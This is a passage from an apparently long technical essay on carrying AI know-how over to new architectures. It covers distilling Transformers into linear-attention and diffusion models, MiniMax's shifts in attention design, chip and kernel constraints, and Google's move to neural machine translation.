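Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, tested several converted models on "needle in a haystack" tasks, which require finding facts hidden in up to 32,000 tokens of text. A RADLADS model with 7 billion parameters succeeded 0.1% of the time, while its teacher never failed. The best earlier conversion kept 68% of its teacher's score. Raje, Nayak and colleagues were testing methods that rival their own, but Goldstein and colleagues also report limits on long, complex tasks, and their students gained less than the teacher from writing longer chains of reasoning.

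Raje and colleagues' own method, OPAL, keeps every fourth full-attention layer and replaces the other three quarters with a form of linear attention. They applied it to Qwen3-4B and to MiMo-7B-RL, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Training used about 3 billion tokens in three stages:

| Stage | What the student matches | Text | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The output of each replaced layer | Fixed collection | 100 million |
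| 2 | The teacher's next-word probabilities | Fixed collection, up to 32,000 tokens long | 900 million |
| 3 | The teacher's next-word probabilities | The student's own output | 2 billion |

The third stage begins with outputs of 512 tokens and doubles the length whenever progress stalls, because a student that goes wrong after a few hundred tokens learns little from generating thousands. It also reverses the KL divergence, weighting each term by the student's probability instead of the teacher's. This penalises the student mainly for generating text to which the teacher assigns low probability.

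Both students matched their teachers' average retrieval scores and kept 83% and 93% of the teachers' average scores in mathematical reasoning. In a controlled comparison with 400 million tokens, training on the student's own output gave 33.3% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 17.1% for training on fixed text and 17.5% for training on text written by the teacher. So most of the advantage came from training the student on text that contained its own mistakes. The evenly spaced layers that had performed poorly in Li and colleagues' experiments were evidently good enough with this kind of training.

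The recovery is incomplete. The Qwen student solved 52.5% of the AIME problems after full training, compared with 73.8% for the teacher, and the students kept 87% and 94% of common-sense performance. OPAL's success also depends on the remaining full-attention layers, since only they have direct access to all earlier tokens. Memory use on texts of 128,000 tokens falls only to about a quarter of the original because these layers still store every earlier key and value. Output at high load roughly doubles.

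Other results suggest that the method is fairly general. Mamba-3 worked about as well as the linear attention chosen first. With three quarters of its layers limited to a window of 256 tokens and no distillation, the Qwen model scored 17.4% on a mathematics test on which OPAL scored 92%. The Chinese laboratory MiniMax also failed to convert a model to windowed attention. The MiMo student kept 93% of its teacher's mathematical ability without any reinforcement learning of its own, so distillation can pass on the results of reinforcement learning even if a new architecture is not yet good enough to benefit from such training directly.

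### From next-word prediction to diffusion

Changing the training objective is a harder test, because the student no longer performs the task the teacher was trained for. Diffusion training blanks out each token with probability *t*, chosen at random between 0 and 1. The error is the sum of −ln *p* over the blanks, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the original token. This sum is divided by *t* so that texts with few blanks count as much as texts with many.

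*LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a gradual way to convert autoregressive models into diffusion models. The researchers, at the Chinese technology company Ant Group, started from two of the company's autoregressive models, with 16 and 100 billion parameters. They used block diffusion, which divides a text into blocks, writes the blocks from left to right and fills the blanks within each block in any order. When each block is a single token, this is the same as autoregressive writing.

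The researchers raised the block size from 1 to 4, 32, 64 and then 4,096 tokens, which made the whole training text one block. They did most of the training at that size, where each step needs less computation, and then gradually shrank the blocks to around 32 tokens. Small blocks let the finished model store its calculations for text it has already written and produce answers of any length. According to Bie and colleagues, switching the objective all at once often makes training unstable and damages what the model knew.

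The larger diffusion model averaged 73.2 on a set of 47 tests, and the autoregressive model made from the same base averaged 72.2. In the smaller pair, the diffusion model scored 64.3 and the autoregressive model 65.8. The models in each pair differed in fine-tuning as well as in training objective, so differences of about a point are weak evidence about diffusion itself. The gain in speed is clearer. After extra training to make its predictions more confident, the larger diffusion model wrote 535 tokens a second, about twice as many as two comparable autoregressive models.

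Diffusion models trained from scratch have done worse. Bie and colleagues attribute this largely to less training data and less mature infrastructure. Developers had spent years improving both for autoregressive models. Training from scratch is also so expensive that most such models have had at most 8 billion parameters. If Bie and colleagues are right, the gap directly measures how much performance is lost when know-how is missing. But they don't test their explanation, and part of the gap may come from the objective, since filling in blanks in any order is harder to learn than always predicting the next word.

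Even with the old weights as a starting point, several habits of autoregressive training did not carry over:

| Existing practice | Problem with diffusion | Replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Established hyperparameters | Often a poor fit | New tuning studies, still under way |
| Inherited weights for the blank symbol | The old model never saw a blank, so these weights had shrunk to almost nothing and gradients exploded | Random noise added to the symbol early in training |
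| Packing unrelated documents into one training text | The model learns false connections between them | A rule that confines attention to one document |
| Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers | It needs the exact probability of an answer | An estimate based on random blanks |

Each fix is fairly simple, like the one the AlgoPerf teams made to Schedule-Free AdamW, but somebody first had to work out what was wrong.

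### Why reinforcement learning had to change

The missing probability causes more trouble in reinforcement learning. The usual methods control how strongly each update favours a successful answer by comparing the answer's probability under the new weights with its probability under the old ones.

An answer's probability is easy to compute with an autoregressive model. If the model gives the first word of a two-word answer a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.4, the answer's probability is 0.2. As *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages* (2026) points out, one pass through the network provides all these word probabilities. A diffusion model might have filled in the second word first, or both at once, and the answer's true probability is the sum of the probabilities of all these routes. Ten words have 3,628,800 possible orders even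 if the model fills them in one at a time.

Researchers therefore had to find approximations. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes a method that simplifies the calculation by treating the tokens as independent. In *LLaDA2.1*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026) use a lower bound on the probability, which they calculate for many blocks in parallel. They say that earlier approximations were so noisy and required so much computation that reinforcement learning had been limited to small experiments. LLaDA2.1 scored about a point higher than LLaDA2.0 in its slower, more careful mode, but it could also now correct words it had already written, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole improvement.

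*Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, dates the first reinforcement learning method for diffusion language models to April 2025. Ten months later, LLaDA2.1 applied reinforcement learning to a model with 100 billion parameters, and researchers were still publishing new variants in August 2026. Judging roughly by these dates, the idea of rewarding good answers carried over immediately, but it took most of a year to rework the formula for a large model.

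### Diffusion conversions on a small budget

Researchers spent much of 2026 trying to reduce the compute these conversions need. Peng, Fox and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Retrain—Align* that a language model has already learned how words relate, so a converted model only needs to learn to generate them in a new order. They gave the converted model a text with blanks and the original model the complete text, and trained the converted model to keep its internal states close to the original's. This made conversion up to four times as fast. In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, it also raised the share of HumanEval programming problems solved in at least one of ten attempts from 31.1% to 40.5%.

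Lu, Zhu and Clark had less success with this kind of conversion in *Context-Tower Conversion Preserves Generation While Freezing Retains Knowledge* (2026). They converted a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters using a billion tokens of text. In one version, they retrained some of the model's weights in place. In the other, they added a frozen copy of the original model, which reads the text so far and passes its internal states to the part that fills in blanks.

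| Test | Original | Converted in place | With frozen copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro, short answers about knowledge | 55.4 | 45.4 | 54.6 |
| GSM8K, worked school mathematics | 87.2 | 8.0 | 82.6 |
| MBPP, short programs | 74.6 | 0.4 | 53.4 |
| HumanEval, programs, ten attempts | 89.2 | 6.2 | 71.6 |

The model converted in place retained most of the original's knowledge but could no longer generate long text. Early linear-attention students failed in much the same way, and a test of knowledge alone would again have missed the problem. The version with a frozen copy avoids most of the loss, largely because it keeps the old architecture inside the new one. Freezing explains only part of this, because a version with a trainable copy generated programs about equally well, though its MMLU-Pro score was 13 points lower.

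Lu and colleagues probably got a different result from Peng and colleagues because the amount and kind of training differed. Lu and colleagues' in-place conversion failed even when they added the same matching of internal states. But Peng and colleagues both trained and tested on code. They also trained for 200,000 steps, or roughly 14 billion tokens at the dataset's average length, which is many times more than Lu and colleagues used. An earlier in-place conversion of the same 30-billion-parameter model, trained on 500 billion tokens, matched the original on HumanEval.

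Practice on the student's own output may be a remedy that needs less training, as it was for linear attention. None of the in-place recipes that Lu and colleagues tested used it. Su, Helwig and colleagues used it in *Data-Efficient Autoregressive-to-Diffusion Language Models via On-Policy Distillation* (2026) to convert a model with 8 billion parameters. The conversion took only 66 million tokens and 4.2 × 10^18 operations, about 1/3,000 of the computation used to train a typical notable model of 2023. They first let the student finish a text, then went back to a stage at which some words were still blank. For each blank, the original model supplied its probabilities given the words to its left in the finished text, and the student learned to match them.

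The student also kept abilities that the conversion did not train, including writing in other languages and long chains of reasoning. Developers could therefore apply reinforcement learning to an autoregressive model, where the methods are mature, and then convert it.

Conversion takes more training when less of the original model can be reused. In *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built diffusion models at Nvidia that represent each word as a point in a 16-dimensional space, add random noise and learn to remove it. The original model's word representations had far too many dimensions for this space, so the new ones had to start from random values. Inheriting the other weights still made training faster and the final error lower. The team trained its models on more than 300 billion tokens, nearly a third of the trillion used to train the autoregressive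 model that supplied the weights in their test. They also kept next-word prediction as a second objective, which made training more stable.

Comparisons between these methods are unreliable. Lu and colleagues found that changing how a converted model chooses its words could change its score by a factor of up to 4.8, while the original model's score changed by less than three points. Researchers know how to test autoregressive models fairly but are still working out how to do the same for diffusion models.

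### How far a student can leave its teacher behind

All these students have the same vocabulary as their teacher and nearly the same stack of layers, and they differ mostly in attention. Attention accounts for about a third of the weights in a standard Transformer layer, so developers can replace all of it and still copy the other two thirds. Lu and colleagues trained only about 3% of the weights in their 30-billion-parameter model. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that know-how carries over to a new component, and good evidence that it carries over to a new objective that still concerns text.

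A successor with a different structure could learn only from the teacher's outputs. Goldstein and colleagues mention a 2020 attempt to distil a Transformer into a student with entirely new weights, which needed very long training. This is still a form of carry-over, but it is very different from a $2,000 conversion.

Distillation also limits how good the student can become. In the three-word example, the gradient is zero once the student's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, even if the right answer is always "winter". A student trained only to match its teacher will therefore tend to copy the teacher's faults along with its abilities. A 7-billion-parameter RADLADS student, taught by the 72-billion-parameter model, scored below its teacher on all seven reported tests, although it beat the original 7-billion-parameter Transformer on five of them.

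Students sometimes do better than their teachers. Raje and colleagues' MiMo student scored 84.8% on GSM8K, while its teacher scored 80.2%. Such results need checking, because the cause can be trivial. One model converted by Lu and colleagues scored higher than the original on questions about a passage because it wrote shorter answers, which the scoring method favoured.

DeiT, an image Transformer that Touvron and colleagues presented in 2021, learned from a convolutional network and became more accurate than its teacher. But it also trained on the correct labels, so the teacher wasn't its only source of information. A new architecture could likewise learn from a language model first and from experiments, rewards or video later.

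The head start may then be worth less than the conversion figures suggest. Suppose that bringing a successor up to the level of today's language models would take 10% of the computation its developers plan to use. Even a perfect copy that took no computation would save them only that 10%, unless it also made the successor learn faster afterwards.

If language models are a dead end because of their training objective, copying one into a new architecture could preserve the problem. In the method of Su and colleagues, the student's input includes the words on both sides of a blank, but the teacher's probabilities depend only on the words to the left. For "The river froze because it ___ cold", the teacher's probabilities don't take "cold" into account. The student therefore isn't directly trained to use the later word, although that ability is one of the main reasons to want a diffusion model.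 Similarly, a teacher whose weights stay fixed during use provides no examples of how a continual learner should change its own.

For more distant successors, the technique seems to carry over better than the trained model's knowledge. *BlockVLA* (2026) converts models that turn images and instructions into robot movements so that they use block diffusion, but the starting model already controls robots. In *SpikeBERT* (2023), Lv and colleagues trained a network of spiking units to imitate BERT, an early language model from Google, and the network classified texts nearly as well as BERT. It had a Transformer-like layout and learned by gradient descent, so it is only a partial example of a new computing basis.

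A world model such as JEPA doesn't produce word probabilities, so KL divergence can't be used to compare its outputs with a language model's. Matching internal states can still work. V-JEPA 2 is trained to predict the summaries that a slowly changing copy of itself produces from video, which is close to distillation with the network as its own teacher.

Conversion may be most valuable as a cheap way to test a new architecture. A group that can't afford to train a model with 72 billion parameters can put a new kind of memory into an existing one and see how it performs. But this test favours designs that resemble the teacher. Goldstein and colleagues suspect that a short conversion doesn't give the student enough time to learn to use mechanisms the teacher lacked, so a design that would do well if trained from scratch could perform poorly after conversion.

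## Chips, software and laboratories that changed architecture

Designs that resemble the Transformer also have an advantage because engineers have built existing chips and software around a few operations, most importantly the multiplication of large matrices.

### Arithmetic and memory traffic

A chip must fetch numbers from memory before calculating with them, and fetching is often the slower part. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic but read only about 3.35 × 10^12 bytes a second from its main memory. Unless it does at least about 300 operations for every byte it reads, its multipliers sit idle part of the time.

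Multiplying two square matrices with *n* rows takes about 2*n*³ operations. Each number occupies two bytes, so reading both matrices and writing the result moves 6*n*² bytes. That makes *n*/3 operations per byte, or 1,365 when *n* = 4,096, which is more than enough for the chip to run at top speed. Multiplying one of these matrices by a list of 4,096 numbers takes 2*n*² operations but moves slightly more than 2*n*² bytes. At about one operation per byte, the chip runs at a three-hundredth of its top speed.

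An LSTM reads a text one word at a time, so it multiplies its weight matrices by one list of numbers at a time. Training on 64 texts at once raises the ratio to about 60, which is still too low. A Transformer in training processes all the tokens of a text together, so a single text of 4,096 tokens gives it a whole matrix to multiply by. The gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured do not include this advantage.

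An architecture's speed also depends on its software. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. A simple kernel for full attention would write a table with a score for every pair of tokens to memory, then read it back. For a text of 10,000 tokens, the table takes 200 megabytes. FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, works through the table in tiles small enough for the fast memory beside the multipliers and never stores the whole table. It produces the same result with much less memory traffic. A new architecture has no such kernels at first, so an early speed test may reflect its software more than its design.

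### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if other ideas are better. Its main example is deep learning. By 1989 researchers had trained convolutional networks with backpropagation, but they had to use ordinary processors, which are bad at large matrix multiplications. They did not turn to GPUs, which were designed for graphics, until the 2000s. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs.

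Few companies will build a chip for an unproven idea. Hooker cites a 2019 estimate that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. The most advanced chips probably cost more now, but money may no longer be the main obstacle, since LeCun's AMI Labs alone has raised over a billion dollars. The development time would still be a problem for anyone who expects a successor architecture to catch up within months.

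Capsule networks recognise images with small groups of units, called capsules, in place of single units. Barham and Isard (2019) report in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* that these networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on GPUs and Google's own AI chips, because nobody had written fast kernels for their unusual calculations.

One solution was to let a compiler search for a new kernel. In one test, the search beat a hand-written kernel after 17 minutes, but a network needs many kernels. In another, even for an ordinary convolution, an hour of searching produced a kernel eight times slower than it should have been. The easiest and fastest solution was to build capsules from operations the software already supported, although this meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary. Barham and Isard describe a "performance cliff"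 that researchers meet whenever they try a calculation that nobody has yet identified as important.

Capsule networks might have failed even with better tools, and Hooker accepts that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies her argument to language models and warns that chips tuned for Transformers could hold back text diffusion. This example looks weak so far, because Ant Group's 100-billion-parameter diffusion model generated text about twice as fast as comparable autoregressive models. The speedup came partly from filling in many words at once, which suits chips that need large matrices.

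As with optimisers, the record overstates how well chips carry over to new architectures, because researchers mostly develop ideas that run well on the chips they have. If AGI needs an architecture that doesn't suit those chips, such as a network of spiking units, researchers may reject it because it seems slow.

### What Google's chips came to run

The long record of Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) shows what happens to specialised chips when architectures change. Google began using the first version in 2015, two years before the Transformer. It had a grid of 65,536 multipliers for matrix multiplication and could run trained networks but not train them. Jouppi and colleagues, who developed the chips, published the first figures on their use in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017) and later ones in *TPU v4* (2023). The table shows the share of TPU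 use by type of network.

| Type of network | July 2016, TPU v1, running models | April 2019, TPU v3, training and running | February 2020, TPU v4 Lite, running | October 2022, TPU v4, training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-layer perceptrons and recommendation models | 61% | 27% | 25% | 24% |
| Recurrent networks, such as LSTMs | 29% | 21% | 29% | 2% |
| Convolutional networks | 5% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
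| Transformers | none | 21% | 28% | 57% |

The columns mix figures for training models with figures for running them, so the changes between columns are only approximate. The chips also changed, with later versions gaining, for example, the more precise arithmetic that training requires. The second column is the most useful. Google announced TPU v3 in May 2018, eleven months after the Transformer paper. If a chip takes two to three years to develop, Google's engineers had probably settled most of the design before they could know that Transformers would matter. A year after the announcement, Transformers already accounted for a fifth of the chip's use.

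All four types of network spend much of their time multiplying matrices, which explains why the same basic chip design kept working. This is good evidence that chips carry over to a new component or a new objective, but weak evidence that they would carry over to a new computing basis, because none of these networks had one.

Some newer chips give up this flexibility to gain speed. In June 2024 the American start-up Etched announced Sohu, a chip that runs only Transformers, and accepted that it would be useless if another architecture replaced Transformers. Taalas, a Canadian company, builds the weights of a single model into each chip. Its first product, presented in February 2026, runs the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 at about 17,000 tokens a second. Such a chip can't run a newer Transformer, let alone a different architecture. But Taalas says it can turn a new model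 into a chip within two months, so its production method might still be useful after a change of architecture, even if its existing chips were not.

Chips like these matter little to the argument for carry-over while most AI runs on GPUs and TPUs, but they would matter a lot if companies came to rely on them. Premise 4 (that existing resources will suit a successor with little rework) would then be false for chips, the most expensive resource.

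### MiniMax tries linear attention

MiniMax changed its mind about attention twice in 17 months and was unusually open about its reasons. *MiniMax-01* (2025) describes the company's first hybrid model, which has 456 billion parameters and one full-attention layer after every seven linear-attention layers.

Researchers had proposed linear attention nine years earlier, but none of the leading open models had adopted it. MiniMax's explanation fits the hardware lottery. Each token updates the memory that the next one reads, so a straightforward program has to process tokens one by one and can't give the chip large matrices to multiply.

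MiniMax's researchers had avoided this problem with a method called lightning attention. It splits the text into blocks, compares the tokens within each block directly, and updates the memory only once per block. Both steps consist of matrix multiplications. In speed tests of models with 3 billion parameters, it was the only linear design that trained faster than full attention with FlashAttention-2, a hand-tuned kernel. The other designs, including Mamba-2, were no faster, even though they also avoid the quadratic cost of full attention.

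The hybrid did better in small experiments. With 28 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, it scored 32.2 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, while a full-attention model scored 28.2. MiniMax also fitted curves to results from models of up to 7 billion parameters. The hybrid had a lower error for the same computation *C*, but its error fell in proportion to *C*^(−0.0763), slightly more slowly than the *C*^(−0.0798) of full attention. If that small difference is real, the hybrid's lead shrinks as models grow.

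The change required a lot of engineering because existing software for spreading a model over many chips was designed for full attention. MiniMax reports "a complete redesign" of its systems for training and running models. Its new code for running the model reached over 75% of the theoretical speed of Nvidia's H20 chip. The company could still use ordinary GPUs, mixture-of-experts layers and an Adam-type optimiser.

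### Trouble in reinforcement learning

MiniMax then trained this model to reason. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the resulting model needed about a quarter as many operations as DeepSeek-R1, a full-attention model, to write 100,000 tokens. This reduces the computation needed for reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a huge number of practice answers. The full run took three weeks on 512 chips, which cost about $535,000 to rent.

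At first, however, the model's rewards did not rise. Reinforcement learning typically uses one program to generate answers quickly and another to calculate gradients, and both should give each word the same probability. In the hybrid, the probabilities differed because the two programs rounded numbers differently. The researchers checked each layer and traced most of the error to very large values in the last one. Calculating that layer in 32-bit arithmetic solved the problem. The researchers had not seen this problem in smaller models with full attention, but those models also lacked mixture-of-experts layers, so linear attention may not be the only cause.

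The usual settings for AdamW failed as well. Most gradients were smaller than 10^−14, but the default value of ε, the number that prevents division by zero, was 10^−8. For a steady gradient of 10^−14, the size of Adam's step is

η × 10^−14 / (10^−14 + 10^−8),

which is about a millionth of the learning rate η. MiniMax reduced ε to 10^−15, which brings the step back to 91% of η. It also made Adam's average of squared gradients respond faster, because successive gradients had little in common. The optimiser carried over to the hybrid, but a default that most developers never think about did not.

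Another repair also helped ordinary Transformers. Common reinforcement learning methods stop learning from a word once its probability has changed too much. In the hybrid, this often excluded words such as "however" and "wait", which are rare but tend to begin a correction. MiniMax developed CISPO, a method that continues to learn from them. On a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and full attention, CISPO matched a competing method in half as many training steps.

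### The return to full attention

MiniMax's next model, M2, had full attention in every layer. On 30 October 2025, MiniMax (2025) published *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* on behalf of Haohai Sun, who led the model's pretraining. Sun said the biggest difficulty was measuring the loss in performance from linear attention. The first hybrid had matched full attention on the standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and long texts, but at larger scale it proved clearly worse at reasoning that combines several steps.

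MiniMax's researchers designed new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to pass them. They still didn't know whether those tests would predict the performance of an even larger model, or what other weaknesses they had missed. Harder tasks also need far more computation to distinguish a real difference between two models from chance, although the hybrid's main purpose is to save computation.

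The software for running linear attention was another problem. In theory, linear attention needs less computation than full attention beyond a few thousand tokens, but in practice many versions spend most of their time moving data. They also don't work easily with standard ways of making models more efficient, such as storing numbers with fewer digits. Linear attention is more sensitive to this than full attention, probably because it keeps updating the same memory, so rounding errors can build up.

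When many requests begin with the same text, such as a long document, companies also keep the keys and values for that text so that the model doesn't have to process it again. With full attention, a server can reuse the first 5,000 tokens of a 6,000-token text by ignoring the last 1,000 entries. Linear attention mixes all the tokens into one table, so the server can do this only if it saved a copy of the table after the 5,000th token.

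Speculative decoding causes a similar difficulty. A small model drafts several words, and the large model checks them all at once. If the large model rejects the third word, a server with full attention deletes the entries from that word on, while one with linear attention has to restore its memory to an earlier state. Sun thought all these problems looked solvable. Sebastian Raschka's *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* describes them as constraints of current software, not limits of every efficient form of attention.

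MiniMax also tried to save computation by converting a full-attention model so that some of its attention covered only a window of recent tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that the researchers trained many arrangements on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The last three rows of the table show scores after fine-tuning.

| Test | Full attention | Windowed hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- |
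| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding the most common words in 32,000 tokens | 99 | 99 |
| Finding the most common words in 128,000 tokens | 90 | 72 |
| Translating a language from reference material in the prompt | 60 | 45 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer service for a telecoms company | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| Customer service for a shop | 62.3 | 67.5 |

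As in the academic conversions, short tests missed most of the damage. Sun's explanation is that a model learns early in pretraining which parts of its attention fetch information from far back in the text, and later training can hardly rearrange them. MiniMax could have left those parts unchanged, but found it nearly impossible to identify them all.

Xiaomi had more success with windows. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) finds that windowed hybrids match or beat full attention if the model can learn to give little or no attention to any token. Sun says the lack of this feature was not MiniMax's problem. MiniMax may have failed because it added the window to a model that had already learned to work without one.

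### Sparse attention in M3

M3, which MiniMax released in June 2026, uses a third approach, which keeps the calculations of full attention but skips most of the text. Lai, Xu and colleagues (*MiniMax Sparse Attention*, 2026) chose this design to reuse as much existing software and hardware as possible.

The model divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens. A small added indexer compares the current token with all the earlier ones and scores each block by its best match. The model then applies ordinary attention to the current token's block and the 15 others with the highest scores, at most 2,048 tokens in all. It still stores every key and value separately, so a server can delete or reuse them as it would with full attention.

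At a million tokens, this reduces the arithmetic in attention 28.4-fold. The arithmetic still grows with the square of the text's length, because the indexer processes every earlier token. The published formulas imply that the indexer accounts for almost 90% of the remaining arithmetic at that length, and that the reduction cannot exceed 32-fold.

Less arithmetic makes a model faster only if the chip doesn't have to wait for data. The attention layers in the test model perform 64 comparisons in parallel, in groups of 16 that share their keys and values. If the chip handles one token at a time, it uses each block it fetches for only 16 comparisons, or about 16 operations per byte. MiniMax's kernel fetches each block once and processes together all the tokens that selected it, which raises the ratio to about 83 operations per byte. By the simple measure above, the chip still waits for memory,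 but it works about five times as efficiently.

Distillation helped to train the new component, the indexer. A block is either selected or not, so gradients can't pass through the choice. Lai and colleagues therefore used the KL divergence to train the indexer to imitate the main attention. In early trials this harmed the rest of the model. They think the training was also simplifying the main attention, because that made it easier to imitate. They solved this by stopping the indexer's gradients from reaching the rest of the model.

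They then trained three versions of a model with 109 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens each. One used full attention, one used sparse attention after a short warm-up, and one began switching from full to sparse attention with 400 billion tokens left. Their MMLU scores were 67.0, 67.2 and 66.8. On programming tests, the version that switched did worse than full attention on HumanEval (57.9 against 61.0) but slightly better on BigCodeBench (45.7 against 44.8). After further training on long texts, the switched version scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, while full attention scored 72.0. This conversion probably worked better than the windowed one because the model can still look up distant text.

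The plan to reuse software largely succeeded. The developers of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, supported M3 from the day it was released. They kept their usual storage for keys and values and could build on existing methods for reusing shared text. But they had to write new kernels for scoring blocks, selecting them and calculating attention, with separate versions for reading a prompt and writing an answer. Speculative decoding also needed changes, because the kernels for writing had to handle requests that add more than one token at a time.

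They wrote some of these kernels in Triton, a programming language for GPU kernels, and M3 ran on AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's. The performance cliff of 2019 therefore seems less steep now, at least for designs this close to the Transformer. AI agents can also now write some kernels.

### How much faster M3 is

MiniMax has published two sets of speed figures for texts of a million tokens.

| Where the figures appear | Compared with | Reading a prompt | Writing |
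| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research paper by Lai and colleagues | Full attention with the same number and size of heads | 14.2× | 7.6× |
| Announcement of M3 | The previous generation, M2 | more than 9× | more than 15× |

The second set comes from MiniMax's announcement, which doesn't name the older model. SemiAnalysis' *minimax m3* quotes a model description that identifies the older model as M2. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) reports that a diagram the company posted on 26 May gave 9.7 and 15.6.

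Only the paper isolates the effect of sparse attention, because M3 differs from M2 in many other ways. M3 has 428 billion parameters and uses 22 billion for each token, according to NVIDIA, while M2 has 230 billion and uses about 10 billion. M2 also stores twice as many sets of keys and values per layer as the model in the paper, which may explain why the gain in writing speed looks larger against M2. The comparison at a million tokens is also somewhat artificial, because M2 was built for texts of up to 192,000 tokens.

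Even in the paper, the measured gain was only half of the 28.4-fold saving in arithmetic for reading and about a quarter of it for writing. Selecting blocks and gathering the tokens that need them takes time, and the chip has to read memory in a less regular order. Estimating a successor's gain from its operation count alone would have overstated it by a factor of two to four.

### Laboratories that kept linear attention

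Other laboratories faced similar problems but kept linear attention. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, has three layers of linear attention for each layer of full attention. MiniMax's reasons for leaving linear attention were therefore not decisive for every company with similar chips and customers.

For *Kimi Linear* (2025), Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, trained a 48-billion-parameter hybrid of linear and full attention and, using an identical recipe, a full-attention model for comparison. The hybrid scored higher across the tests and generated text up to six times as fast with a context of a million tokens. The training recipe evidently carried over well, but Moonshot had to develop a new kernel for its version of linear attention, and released the kernel together with code for vLLM.

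Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, from December 2025, combines Mamba layers with only six layers of full attention. Nvidia trained it on 25 trillion tokens of text, of which a little over 3 trillion were new since the previous generation. Nvidia could therefore reuse most of its data. But the previous generation already included hybrids, so this is weaker evidence that data would carry over from a pure Transformer.

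Laboratories are still changing the type of attention they use. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, a survey from September 2026, lists a newer Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, that introduced the company's own sparse attention. Laboratories seem able to replace attention from one generation to the next, so a change of this size need not delay progress by years. But they kept the layers, data and objective mostly the same, so it is unknown how much a larger change would delay progress.

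Reports from laboratories describe problems that small experiments miss. The precision problem in M1 appeared only in a large reinforcement-learning run, and the hybrid's weakness in reasoning became clear only at scale. But companies usually change many things at once. Between M1 and M2, MiniMax halved the number of parameters and changed the training data as well as the attention, so we can't tell from M2's performance how much linear attention had held M1 back. The comparisons in *Kimi Linear* and by Lai and colleagues are better evidence, though in both cases a company was testing a design it wanted to promote.

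Companies also have reasons to describe their current architecture favourably. In January 2025 MiniMax reported that its hybrid matched full attention and surpassed it at retrieving information from long texts. It publicly discussed the hybrid's weakness in reasoning only after returning to full attention, in a post that also invited readers to apply for jobs.

Failures that never lead to a product are even less likely to become public, so the published record probably understates how hard it is to change architecture. MiniMax described its failed windowed conversion partly because it had left the code in M2's public release and users asked why the model didn't use it.

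## Earlier changes of method within AI

Replacing one kind of attention with another is a small change compared with those since the 1980s in which researchers abandoned the main method of a field of AI. This has happened several times, and the researchers' papers and recollections show what they could still use afterwards.

### Machine translation

Until 2016, Google Translate relied on phrase-based statistics. To translate a French sentence *f*, a system of this kind, in its basic form, looked for the English sentence *e* with the highest value of

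P(*f* | *e*) × P(*e*).

The first factor measures how well the two sentences match. Engineers estimated it from parallel texts, which are texts paired with human translations, such as the records of the Canadian Parliament. An alignment model identified which words probably corresponded, and a phrase table listed matching fragments with their probabilities. The second factor measures whether *e* is good English, which a separate language model could learn from English text alone.

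A neural translation system calculates P(*e* | *f*) directly, one English word at a time, so it needs neither an alignment model nor a phrase table. At first, researchers used neural networks only as components of statistical systems, as Stahlberg describes in *Neural Machine Translation* (2019). In September 2014, three papers showed how a single network could do the whole translation.

Google's Quoc Le co-wrote one of them, and The New York Times' *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016) describes how the company turned its method into a product. Engineers needed two months to reproduce Le's results in TensorFlow, Google's new machine-learning software, and even Le couldn't always explain the original code. In early 2016 Macduff Hughes, the head of Google Translate, guessed that switching to a neural system would take three years. About a month later, the neural system beat the old one on English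 and French by seven points of BLEU, the standard measure of translation quality. The old system had improved by less than half as much in four years, and Hughes suspended all work on it.

Google's move to neural machine translation took 13.5 months, from September 2015 to the launch of eight languages in November 2016, according to Schuster, who led the project (*Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google*, 2017). By August 2017 the system covered 97 languages.

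Much of that time went into problems the old system didn't have. The network at first took ten seconds to translate a ten-word sentence. In two months, the team cut this to 0.2 seconds with better algorithms and Google's TPU chips. The chips' design had been almost complete when Le and his colleagues showed that neural translation was possible. The network also had to give a probability to every word it knew, and the training texts contained about 97 million distinct "words". Wu, Schuster and colleagues solved this by splitting rare words into pieces, so that "feud" became "fe" and "ud" (*Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, 2016). They borrowed the method from Google's speech recognition system, where it had helped with Japanese and Korean.

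Parallel texts remained useful after the change, but how useful depended on how many there were. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) trained both kinds of system on the same texts to translate English into Spanish. The table gives their BLEU scores.

| English words in the training texts | Neural | Phrase-based |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 million | 1.6 | 16.4 |
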